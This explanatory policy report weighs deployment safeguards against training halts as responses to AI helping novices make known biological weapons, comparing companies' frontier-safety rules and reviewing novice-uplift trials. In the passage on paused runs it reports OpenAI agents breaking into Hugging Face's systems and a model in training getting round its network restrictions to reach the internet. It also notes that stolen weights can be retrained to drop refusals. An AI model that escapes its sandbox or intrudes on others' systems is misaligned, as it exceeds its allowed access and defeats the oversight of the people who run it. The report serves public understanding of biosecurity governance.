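# Deployment safeguards or training halts as the response to AI that helps novices make known biological weapons

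## What novice uplift is and the two ways to respond to it

Novice uplift is the extra ability that artificial intelligence gives people with basic technical training. The worry is mostly about biological weapons. A large language model (a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that learns from large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language) might guide a novice through laboratory work that used to take years of practice.

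Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. That is a much weaker claim than saying the models have already given such help, and much of the dispute since has been about how much weight it deserves.

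People who take the danger seriously propose two kinds of response. One limits what users can get from an existing model. The other stops developers from training more capable models until they meet some condition.

### Novices, experts and what anyone can look up

A novice in this debate is someone with some technical training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe to release, counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. Anthropic's counterpart, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as its example. Such a person may have taken laboratory classes but never run a virology project. The debate concerns known agents, meaning pathogens or toxins that already exist or that someone has made before.

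Expert uplift is the extra ability that AI gives trained specialists or well-resourced teams, especially to develop new biological agents. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that, without the model, would have to recruit one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. METR, an AI-safety group, makes a similar distinction in its sample safety policy for developers. Expert uplift could make the worst possible attack worse, while novice uplift leaves the worst case about the same but increases the number of people who could cause it.

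Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. The skill to make a biological weapon and the wish to use one almost never occur in the same person. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the article quotes, fears that cheap access to a capable model will give the skill to malicious people of ordinary ability. The anthrax figure also supports a calmer reading, since it suggests that the wish is very rare. But the number of people with the skill still matters, and the case for worrying about novices is that a very small fraction of many millions is far more people than the same fraction of a few tens of thousands.

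A model that only repeated what a search engine finds would give novices no uplift, because they could already get that information. Early sceptics argued that models did only this, and recipes for biological agents have indeed been widely available for years. But Jasper Götting, a researcher at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that asking one question and getting everything put together is still starkly different from hunting for the pieces oneself and probably failing. Laboratory work also depends on knowing why an experiment failed and what to change next time, which textbooks teach badly. A model that can diagnose failures can help with this, much as a tutor would.

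Experts can catch a model's mistakes, but Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who collected oral histories of cold-war weapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that users who need a model's help will not know when it is misleading them. This is one reason a model that does very well on written biology questions may still do little for a novice in the lab.

### Compared with what?

Uplift is the difference between a novice's chance of success with AI and without it, so measuring it requires both figures. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a randomised trial of novices on core laboratory tasks, all relevant to producing a virus. Four of the novices who had AI models completed the tasks, compared with five in the group that had only the internet.

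Developers do not agree on the baseline, the point of comparison for measuring uplift. OpenAI measures novice uplift against unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. For its expert threshold, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A third option is to compare a new model with what rival companies already offer. This measures marginal risk, the risk that the new model adds.

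The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured uplift. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 novices succeed at a difficult piece of laboratory work with the tools of 2021, 30 succeed with the AI models already on the market, and 32 succeed with a new model. The new model's uplift is 22 people in 1,000 measured against the 2021 tools, but only 2 in 1,000 measured against its rivals. Both figures are correct. The first measures how much AI as a whole has added to the danger, and the second measures how much danger the company would prevent by withholding its model.

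Marginal risk is the right measure for a single company's decision, but it is a poor one for the whole industry because every developer can go ahead on the grounds that its own model adds only a little risk, while the total rises. Anthropic partly concedes this. It reserves the right to justify its decisions by marginal risk, but commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its share of the total is small.

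### The stages of an attack

A would-be attacker has to obtain materials and equipment, make the agent, and spread it. Information helps at every stage but is not enough to complete any of them. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials as a remaining barrier, though not an absolute one.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that a group can make a weapon and still fail to use it effectively. In 1995 it made sarin, a nerve agent, and released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50. The attack might have killed hundreds if the cult had not botched the release. Sarin is a chemical weapon, so the parallel with biological weapons is loose.

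An attacker has to complete every stage, so the chances of completing each one multiply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone has a one in ten chance at each of the three stages, and so a one in a thousand chance of completing them all. An AI model that doubles only the chance of making the agent raises the overall chance to two in a thousand, while one that doubles the chance at all three stages raises it to eight in a thousand. Real stages are less independent than this, since someone who can complete one is more likely to complete the next, but the example shows why a result about one stage can't be treated as a result about the whole attack. Most tests of AI models concern the design and production of an agent. Götting says the operational side of an attack is less well understood, and as of May 2026 Hindustan Times knew of no study on whether AI could help someone sustain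 production long enough to make a weapon at scale.

Some defences act on these other stages rather than on AI. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can check what customers are buying, and public-health agencies can look for early signs of an outbreak. OpenAI calls for more of both. These defences would be worth having under either response, and they reduce the harm from choosing the wrong response.

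### Where each response acts

Developers train a model in stages. In the first, called pretraining, a very large number of computers process the training text and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts that text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Further training, which includes reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones), makes the model a useful assistant and teaches it to refuse some requests. Developers also test models during training. OpenAI, for instance, runs biology tests to get an early measure of what a model can do.

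Release also happens in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, distinguishes among research, internal deployment to the company's own employees, and external deployment to customers. The weights of most leading commercial models never leave the developer's control. Customers send questions to the model and receive answers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

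A deployment safeguard works on that exchange of question and answer, by limiting what users can obtain from a finished model. When Anthropic (2026) set out its plans, it described four layers:

- access controls, which loosen or tighten the rules according to who the user is;
- classifiers, separate models that read prompts and answers and block the dangerous ones;
- slower monitoring, which goes over the exchanges in more depth;
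- a routine for finding and closing new jailbreaks, the ways of prompting that get a model to give answers it should withhold.

OpenAI also suspends the accounts of people who misuse its models and may notify the police in egregious cases. Refusals count as a deployment safeguard even though developers instil them during training, because their purpose is to limit what a user gets.

Weight security protects a model's weights from theft. Classifiers and account checks run on the developer's computers, so a thief who copies the weights avoids these safeguards and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. For this reason, Anthropic treats theft and misuse as separate problems. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) describes one standard that makes weights harder to steal and another that limits misuse for weapons, both introduced at the launch of the same model. Weight security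 still belongs with deployment safeguards, because it also limits who can get help from an existing model.

A training halt is a pause in training more capable models until the developers meet a stated condition. It does not affect access to models already on sale. Anthropic gave a small example in November 2026, when Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the company's current models remained as available as before.

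### Halts, delays, pauses and bans

News reports use "pause" for several different things, and an argument for one of them is often no argument for another.

A developer that delays a release keeps a trained model from the public but can still study it, use it internally, and train its successor. A partial version of this restricts access to a few users, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Hindustan Times recommends the same treatment for any model that makes a large jump in dangerous biology, until researchers know how much uplift it gives. The proposal responds to the slow pace of trials. In the six months that Active Site took to publish its trial, four newer frontier models (the most capable of their day) came out with better biological skills. However, a trained model could be stolen while it awaits release.

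A paused run is a training run interrupted partway, usually while engineers fix a fault. OpenAI had two such interruptions in 2026. In August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold after its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face (The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In September a model in training got round its network restrictions and reached the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days (ITHome, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, in Chinese). Neither pause was related to biology. They show that a large developer can stop training on short notice, but not whether it could sustain a halt.

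Anthropic's six-week delay falls somewhere between a pause and a halt. The company put off starting a new, more capable model to reach a higher standard of security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend), so the delay had a condition of sorts as well as a set date. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's own account, in which he calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. People who call for a halt usually want a longer one that binds every leading developer.

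A ban on one use is the narrowest measure. OpenAI forbids the use of its products to cause harm, and Anthropic designed its 2025 protections to refuse only a very narrow set of topics. The developer still sells the model and continues training, and nearly all users notice no difference. How well a ban works depends on how well the developer can detect the people who break it.

### The question

When AI models help people with basic training make known biological weapons, should developers limit access to their current models, halt the training of the next ones, or do both?

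A company can do both. In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The promise was meant to make sure that the safeguards got built. The current version drops it, though Anthropic says it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for safeguards at the novice tier and reserves a halt for the expert tier, but the company has been rewriting that document since August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

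Training halts and deployment safeguards cover different models. If current models already give novices meaningful help, a halt would not remove that help, and developers need working safeguards whether or not they stop training. If only the next generation would provide such help, a halt could prevent it entirely, including any help from stolen models, which classifiers cannot block. Much therefore depends on how much today's models help novices and how well their safeguards work.

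## What developers' rules require at each biological tier

The large AI companies write and publish rules for what they will do when a model becomes able to help with something catastrophic. They decide for themselves when a model has reached that point, and they can change the rules at any time. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and uses separate documents to comply with laws such as California's SB 53. Still, the companies' rules are the best public evidence of which dangers each company thinks would justify stopping work.

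Anthropic and OpenAI each set two thresholds, a novice tier for novice uplift and a higher expert tier for expert uplift. Anthropic calls the tiers CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, and OpenAI calls them High and Critical. The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, with version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025.

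| Company and tier | What the model can do | What the company requires of itself | Does crossing the threshold stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, novice (CB-1) | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Keep its classifiers, access controls, jailbreak testing and weight security at least as strong as they are now | No |
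| Anthropic, expert (CB-2) | Stand in for the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop and deploy a new weapon | Extend those protections to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on early detection and response | No |
| OpenAI, novice (High) | Give people with a basic relevant background meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats | Secure the weights, and put misuse safeguards in place before releasing the model to customers | No |
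| OpenAI, expert (Critical) | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a regulated or new biological threat with laboratory equipment and no human help | Put safeguards in place during development as well as before release | Yes, until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

A model crosses Anthropic's novice threshold, CB-1, by helping someone both get a weapon and deploy it, while OpenAI's High threshold concerns only creating the threat. A model can help a great deal with making an agent and still add little to the chance of a successful attack, so on a literal reading it could reach High before CB-1. The difference has mattered less than it might have, because both companies introduced their protections in 2025 on the grounds that they could no longer rule out the danger.

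For each tier, Anthropic states what it will do itself and what it thinks every leading developer should do. At the novice tier, it says it will keep classifiers at least as robust as the first set it deployed, loosen them only for trusted users, pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, and maintain a number of security controls. It recommends that each developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights. That argument would have to show that people cannot reliably get round the safeguards for long, and that the developer has taken precautions against opportunistic theft. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee that it will, because attackers keep adapting.

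The plan and the recommendation differ much more at the expert tier. This tier covers models that can replace the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt protections strong enough that even well-funded and well-staffed attackers could not reliably jailbreak the model or do catastrophic harm with stolen weights. It thinks this would probably require security at around SL4, the fourth of five levels on a scale from the research organisation RAND. SL4 is meant to stop most operations by the world's most capable hacking agencies.

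Anthropic's own plan for that tier contains no such security target. The company promises to apply protections "at least as strong" as its present ones to a wider set of uses, to identify the most worrying routes to an attack, and to share recommendations with policymakers. It might well do more, but these promises would allow it to protect a model that replaces a world-leading weapons specialist no more strongly than one that helps an undergraduate.

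Anthropic has also changed the wording of its expert threshold. In version 2.1, from March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel weapons, saying only that the new text would better track the threat it had in mind. The current wording describes help with the entire process, including design, testing, formulation and dissemination. A model that made a competent team much faster, but did not make up for the specialist the team lacked, would not meet the threshold.

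### What became of Anthropic's pause promise

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause remained in the first revisions of its policy. Anthropic describes version 2.0, from October 2024, as maintaining a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That version also set out what Anthropic would do if it could not meet the standard that a model required, and this procedure stayed in place until the complete rewrite in version 3.0. Anthropic would first look for interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it found none, it would withdraw the model from customers. It would also pause the training of any model of equal or greater capability until its weight security was good enough.

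From 2023 until early 2026, Anthropic's rules provided for a halt to model training that could be triggered if a model helped people with basic training make known biological weapons. Good enough security would have prevented the halt or ended it.

Version 2.2, from May 2025, made the security standard easier to meet. The standard had already exempted Anthropic from defending against the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version extended the exemption to all sophisticated insiders, eight days before Anthropic announced that the standard was in effect. Anthropic argued that the danger at this tier comes from large numbers of novices using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This argument is reasonable, but a halt depended on Anthropic failing to meet the security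 standard, so lowering the standard made a halt less likely.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the promise, on the grounds that a company which paused alone might simply leave the field to less careful rivals. Anthropic now commits to delaying development in two situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
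- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or one on the way, can make such an argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

A model counts as "highly capable" here if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, regardless of its biological capabilities. It crosses that threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It also does so if AI research speeds up to about two years' worth of progress in one year, plausibly in large part because of automation.

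Suppose Anthropic trained a model that could guide an undergraduate through making a known pathogen and stand in for one of the world's few hundred leading weapons specialists, but still needed human researchers to improve AI. The model would cross both weapons thresholds, but neither commitment to delay would apply.

Poor biological safeguards could still prolong a delay that began for another reason. Anthropic has said that the argument it must make when it is in the lead will follow its industry-wide recommendations, which include those on weapons. Poor safeguards could therefore delay a model capable of automating AI research, but they would not oblige the company to delay a less capable one.

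At the biological tiers, Anthropic does commit to making a significant effort to match a competitor's protection if it is significantly better and Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime. For all other cases, it says only that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment". Anthropic spelled out its freedom to pause in version 3.1, in April 2026, and the six-week delay to its next model shows that it sometimes uses that freedom.

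At both biological tiers, Anthropic's firmest requirements are about explaining its decisions. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that estimates the risk remaining after its safeguards, discusses whether its models have crossed the thresholds, and explains why the benefits justify going ahead. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must explicitly approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide. The trust can ask for an outside review at any time, but one is mandatory only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. These rules make it harder for the company to go ahead quietly, but they don't prevent it from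 going ahead.

### OpenAI's High threshold

OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", measured against the 2021 baseline, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI expects such a model to make terrorist attacks with known agents significantly more likely and frequent. The framework as a whole covers severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

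For a model rated High, OpenAI must have security controls in place during development and safeguards against misuse in place before the model goes to outside customers. OpenAI can therefore train a High model, use it internally and begin work on its successor before the misuse safeguards are ready. Once the safeguards are ready, the company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

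OpenAI puts no number on either its High threshold or its standard for safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, points out that OpenAI does not say whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to count as High. If a million people counted as novices (an invented figure), 0.01% would be 100 people. A hundred more people able to make a biological weapon would be very serious, yet a laboratory trial with a few dozen volunteers would almost certainly miss the effect. The critique considers the kinds of misuse safeguard that OpenAI lists sensible, but finds it very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

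OpenAI fills these gaps with judgement. It first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests a model may have crossed the threshold. The tests cover five stages, from first idea to release of the agent, and include questions about fixing failed laboratory work. If the results are unclear, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for slower studies, which may include work in a real laboratory. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. The Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects while a board committee oversees the process.

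That arrangement lets the group be cautious without waiting for proof. It also lets the group be optimistic when a release is commercially urgent, with no fixed score that outsiders could hold the company to.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold and its halt

A model can reach Critical in biology in two ways. The first is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the top category used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which covers agents that spread easily and kill many of the people they infect. The second is by completing the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a "regulated or novel" biological threat without human intervention when connected to tools and equipment.

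The word "regulated" extends the Critical tier to known agents, because governments regulate pathogens and toxins that they already know to be dangerous. A model that ran a laboratory by itself and made one of these agents would therefore be Critical. A model that coached a novice through the same work by hand would be High, however good its coaching, because it would not be working alone.

This is an awkward place to draw the line. A novice with access to an automated laboratory would need very little skill, and the harm to public health would be the same whether a robot or a person did the lab work. The best defence of the line is that automation removes the practical obstacles that still stop most novices, so it would increase the danger much more than better advice would.

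In the December 2023 beta version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) also rated a model Critical if it enabled anyone, even without training, to create a known threat. A model that did this only for people with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, was rated High. OpenAI would not continue developing a model whose risk remained Critical after safeguards, so its first rules did include a halt over help with known threats when users needed no training. The 2025 version has no such halt.

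Under OpenAI's 2025 rule on halting, which is one line in a table, the company will "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, the halt could end once OpenAI had written down what would be good enough. Other parts of the framework are stricter and require safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so a written specification alone should not be enough to restart. But OpenAI both writes the standard and judges whether it has met it.

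OpenAI can also relax its requirements at both tiers if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. The conditions are fairly demanding: OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, find that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

### How the Critical rule worked for Astra

OpenAI has not yet publicly applied its Critical rule to biology. It has applied the corresponding rule for cybersecurity, which has almost the same wording about halting development.

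OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. By the time OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) eleven days later, it had moved some of Astra's training and testing to more secure systems and was continuing that work there. A significant number of other Astra jobs remained on hold until they could meet the new security standard. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra.

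By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. It reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place, and that Astra's safeguards were now sufficient for release. OpenAI announced the launch in its *Safety overview* (2026) on September 3, 27 days after the first warning. It restricted the model's most advanced hacking abilities for the public and gave a small group of testers more access.

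OpenAI can fairly say that the rule worked, because the company found a danger, held back some of its most valuable work, built protections and then resumed. A sceptic can reply that development never stopped completely, and that one company defined the Critical standard, met it and approved its own work in under a month. OpenAI also said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical before that update.

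A halt over biological capabilities could last longer because the evidence would come in more slowly. OpenAI tested Astra's defences partly by having people and models attack them, which was quick because everything happened on computers. Testing whether a model can really make a biological agent without human help requires laboratory work, which takes longer. The company might instead rely on written tests, because those would be available first.

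### The missing rewrite

On August 18, when OpenAI announced plans to rewrite the framework, Axios noted that most of it dated from 2023. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team, to which the framework had belonged, in July. OpenAI's post said that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment and would involve outside organisations.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by the end of November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still has separate sets of tests for High and Critical biological capability, and its overview of how it manages risk, published the next day, did not announce a new version. The 2025 definitions are therefore the best guide to what OpenAI means by the two tiers, although OpenAI is unlikely to feel tightly bound by them now that it has announced a rewrite.

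A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out risk tiers for hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These are the four risks that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI singles out.

The next version may be quite different. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can still monitor what their models are doing.

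A rule of this kind could hold back training earlier and more often than the Critical rule does. But perplexity measures general ability, and two models with the same score could differ greatly in how much they help a novice in a laboratory. If OpenAI adopted the proposal, its pauses might have little to do with biological risk.

### Which tier current models have reached

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, and described the decision as a precaution. In September 2026 it designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity and called it the first model at that level. It has not announced a Critical model in biology.

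OpenAI also tests and safeguards its specialised models. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), dated October 30, covers a model for life-science research. The addendum reports tests of laboratory troubleshooting and of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and the model's safeguards include trust-based access.

Anthropic has applied its novice-tier protections since May 2025. In the July 2026 policy it promises to "maintain or improve" them, so it clearly thinks this tier's requirements already apply to its models. For the expert tier, Anthropic describes protections that it will extend to more uses, which suggests that it did not think any of its models had crossed that threshold when it wrote the policy.

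The leading models of late 2026 run under novice-tier rules, and their makers have not publicly placed them in the expert biological tier. This is limited evidence of what the models can do. Both companies adopted the novice-tier rules as a precaution, and a model can remain under them indefinitely without anyone showing that it helps novices make a weapon. Each company also judges for itself whether a model belongs in the expert tier, under a definition it can revise.

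### Do companies keep pauses for the expert tier?

OpenAI's 2025 framework broadly calls for safeguards when a model helps novices and a pause when it helps experts, except in the case of a model that makes a known agent without human help. People often describe this as the industry's approach, but it doesn't match Anthropic's rules. Anthropic has had no commitment to pause at either biological tier since February 2026. Before that, its commitment covered both.

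Google DeepMind doesn't fit the description either, because the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework has no higher tier for experts at which a pause could begin. Its single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers models that help people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale. In the first version, from May 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that it would put further deployment or development on hold, or take other precautions, if a model reached the company's warning levels before protections were ready. That promise didn't distinguish between novices and experts, and it let the company choose among these responses.

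Meta is the clearest counterexample, because its Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, could in principle require it to stop developing a model over novice uplift alone. The response depends on how much the model contributes to a catastrophe. Meta would not release a model that would significantly help someone carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, and it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one if it could not reduce the risk. The scenarios include people of low and moderate skill using known biological agents.

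But the word "uniquely" makes this promise much weaker. If a rival's model or a downloadable open-weight model already gave novices the same help, Meta's model would not be the unique cause and the halt would not apply. Under this rule, only the first company to build a dangerous model would have to stop.

xAI has taken a simpler approach. In its Risk Management Framework from August 2025, it set a target for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons in its tests. This has the advantage of being a number that outsiders could check. It measures only a deployment safeguard, however, and a model could meet the target while becoming more and more capable of giving dangerous answers to anyone who got past its refusals. All three of these companies may have changed their rules since those versions, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have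 shown how much can change in a year.

At the novice tier, OpenAI's firmest promise is about release. If it could not build adequate misuse safeguards for a model rated High, its rules would require it to keep the model from customers, but it could still train the next one as long as it kept the weights secure.

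## How much AI models help novices in biology

Deployment safeguards and training halts both respond to the claim that AI models give novices real help. The best test of that claim so far is a laboratory trial that Active Site ran in the summer of 2025, in which models helped much less than most experts had expected. But so few participants succeeded that the result is hard to interpret, and models have improved a great deal since then.

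### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 153 people, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from the biological sciences. Each worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

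The researchers set five tasks that together model viral reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their main measure of success, registered before the trial began, was whether a participant finished the three core tasks. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods, equipment and materials to use.

The study randomly assigned 77 people to a group with access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had internet access but no AI. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before being assigned. The scientists who judged the work did not know which group it came from.

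In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) finished the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, by 3 to 14 percentage points according to Active Site, and slightly worse on the fifth. Its clearest gain was in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing in the laboratory), where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. Even that difference in success rates fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but it met the standard among the 128 people who attended nearly every session.

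AI users also got further before they failed. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Because so few people finished the whole sequence, the researchers then pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a lower chance of success, no effect (a ratio of 1) and more than a doubling, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%.

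### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine people finished the core sequence. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's. The 95% confidence interval for the main result is therefore wide, ranging from AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The trial rules out a very large effect. The researchers designed it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. That would have meant about 31 successes in the AI group, but there were four. In 2025, a chatbot could not take an average undergraduate through this work in a couple of months.

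The trial can't rule out an effect large enough to matter. The researchers calculated that a trial with so few successes had a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, or 58 more successes per 1,000 novices.

Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote for METR that people had disagreed sharply about how well novices do without AI, and that the internet group's result gives later trials a baseline. That baseline is low, but five people with no AI and almost no experience completed all three core tasks in eight weeks.

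In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a Forecasting Research Institute paper, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result before they saw it. Thirty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%.

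The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars of damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, though 30 did not change their estimate and nine raised it. Their median estimate was 0.7% for a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group finished. A fivefold improvement in novices' laboratory skill would only have about doubled their estimate of the risk, which makes sense if laboratory skill is one obstacle among several.

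The trial's conditions helped novices in some ways and hindered them in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and the right materials, and did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. The researchers had also simplified some of the work. But participants couldn't ask anyone for help, even on an internet forum, and had to stop after eight weeks. They also weren't especially good at using AI. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. A determined attacker would have more time and more reason to learn, but would have to find a laboratory.

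### Novices at a computer

AI helps novices much more with tasks done on a screen. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult problems relevant to biosecurity in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study from SecureBio and the American AI company Scale AI. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and working with the internet alone. Another 47 people with science and programming backgrounds did longer tasks on a computer. The researchers randomly assigned each of these 47 to one of the two conditions, usually for a single task. Some problems took up to 13 hours.

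Novices got about 5% of the answers right with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little more than threefold.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about fixing failed laboratory work, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, a large gain for people with no background in the subject. Expert virologists who could use the internet but not AI scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so these results don't show that the novices had become experts.

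The exception was a long virology problem for which every participant received the key scientific paper. Novices scored 53% with AI and 58% without it, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the AI had less to add because participants already had the right information. Some of the benefit that AI brings to novices may therefore come from helping them find information. An error in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected this task, so it is weak evidence either way.

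The novices used ordinary commercial models, and 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards in their written notes. This does not show that they got around the safeguards, because some may never have encountered a refusal.

Before the Active Site results came out, researchers ran a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a routine piece of genetic engineering in bacteria, and gave some of them OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet. The people with AI did somewhat better, but the difference was not statistically significant. With ten participants, only a very large effect would probably have been significant.

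### Trials by the developers

AI companies mostly test how much their models help novices by asking people to write plans. Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, in which novices tried, with and without the model, to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model's help was notable and contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. But earlier in 2025, Anthropic had reported that even the best plan in its tests contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

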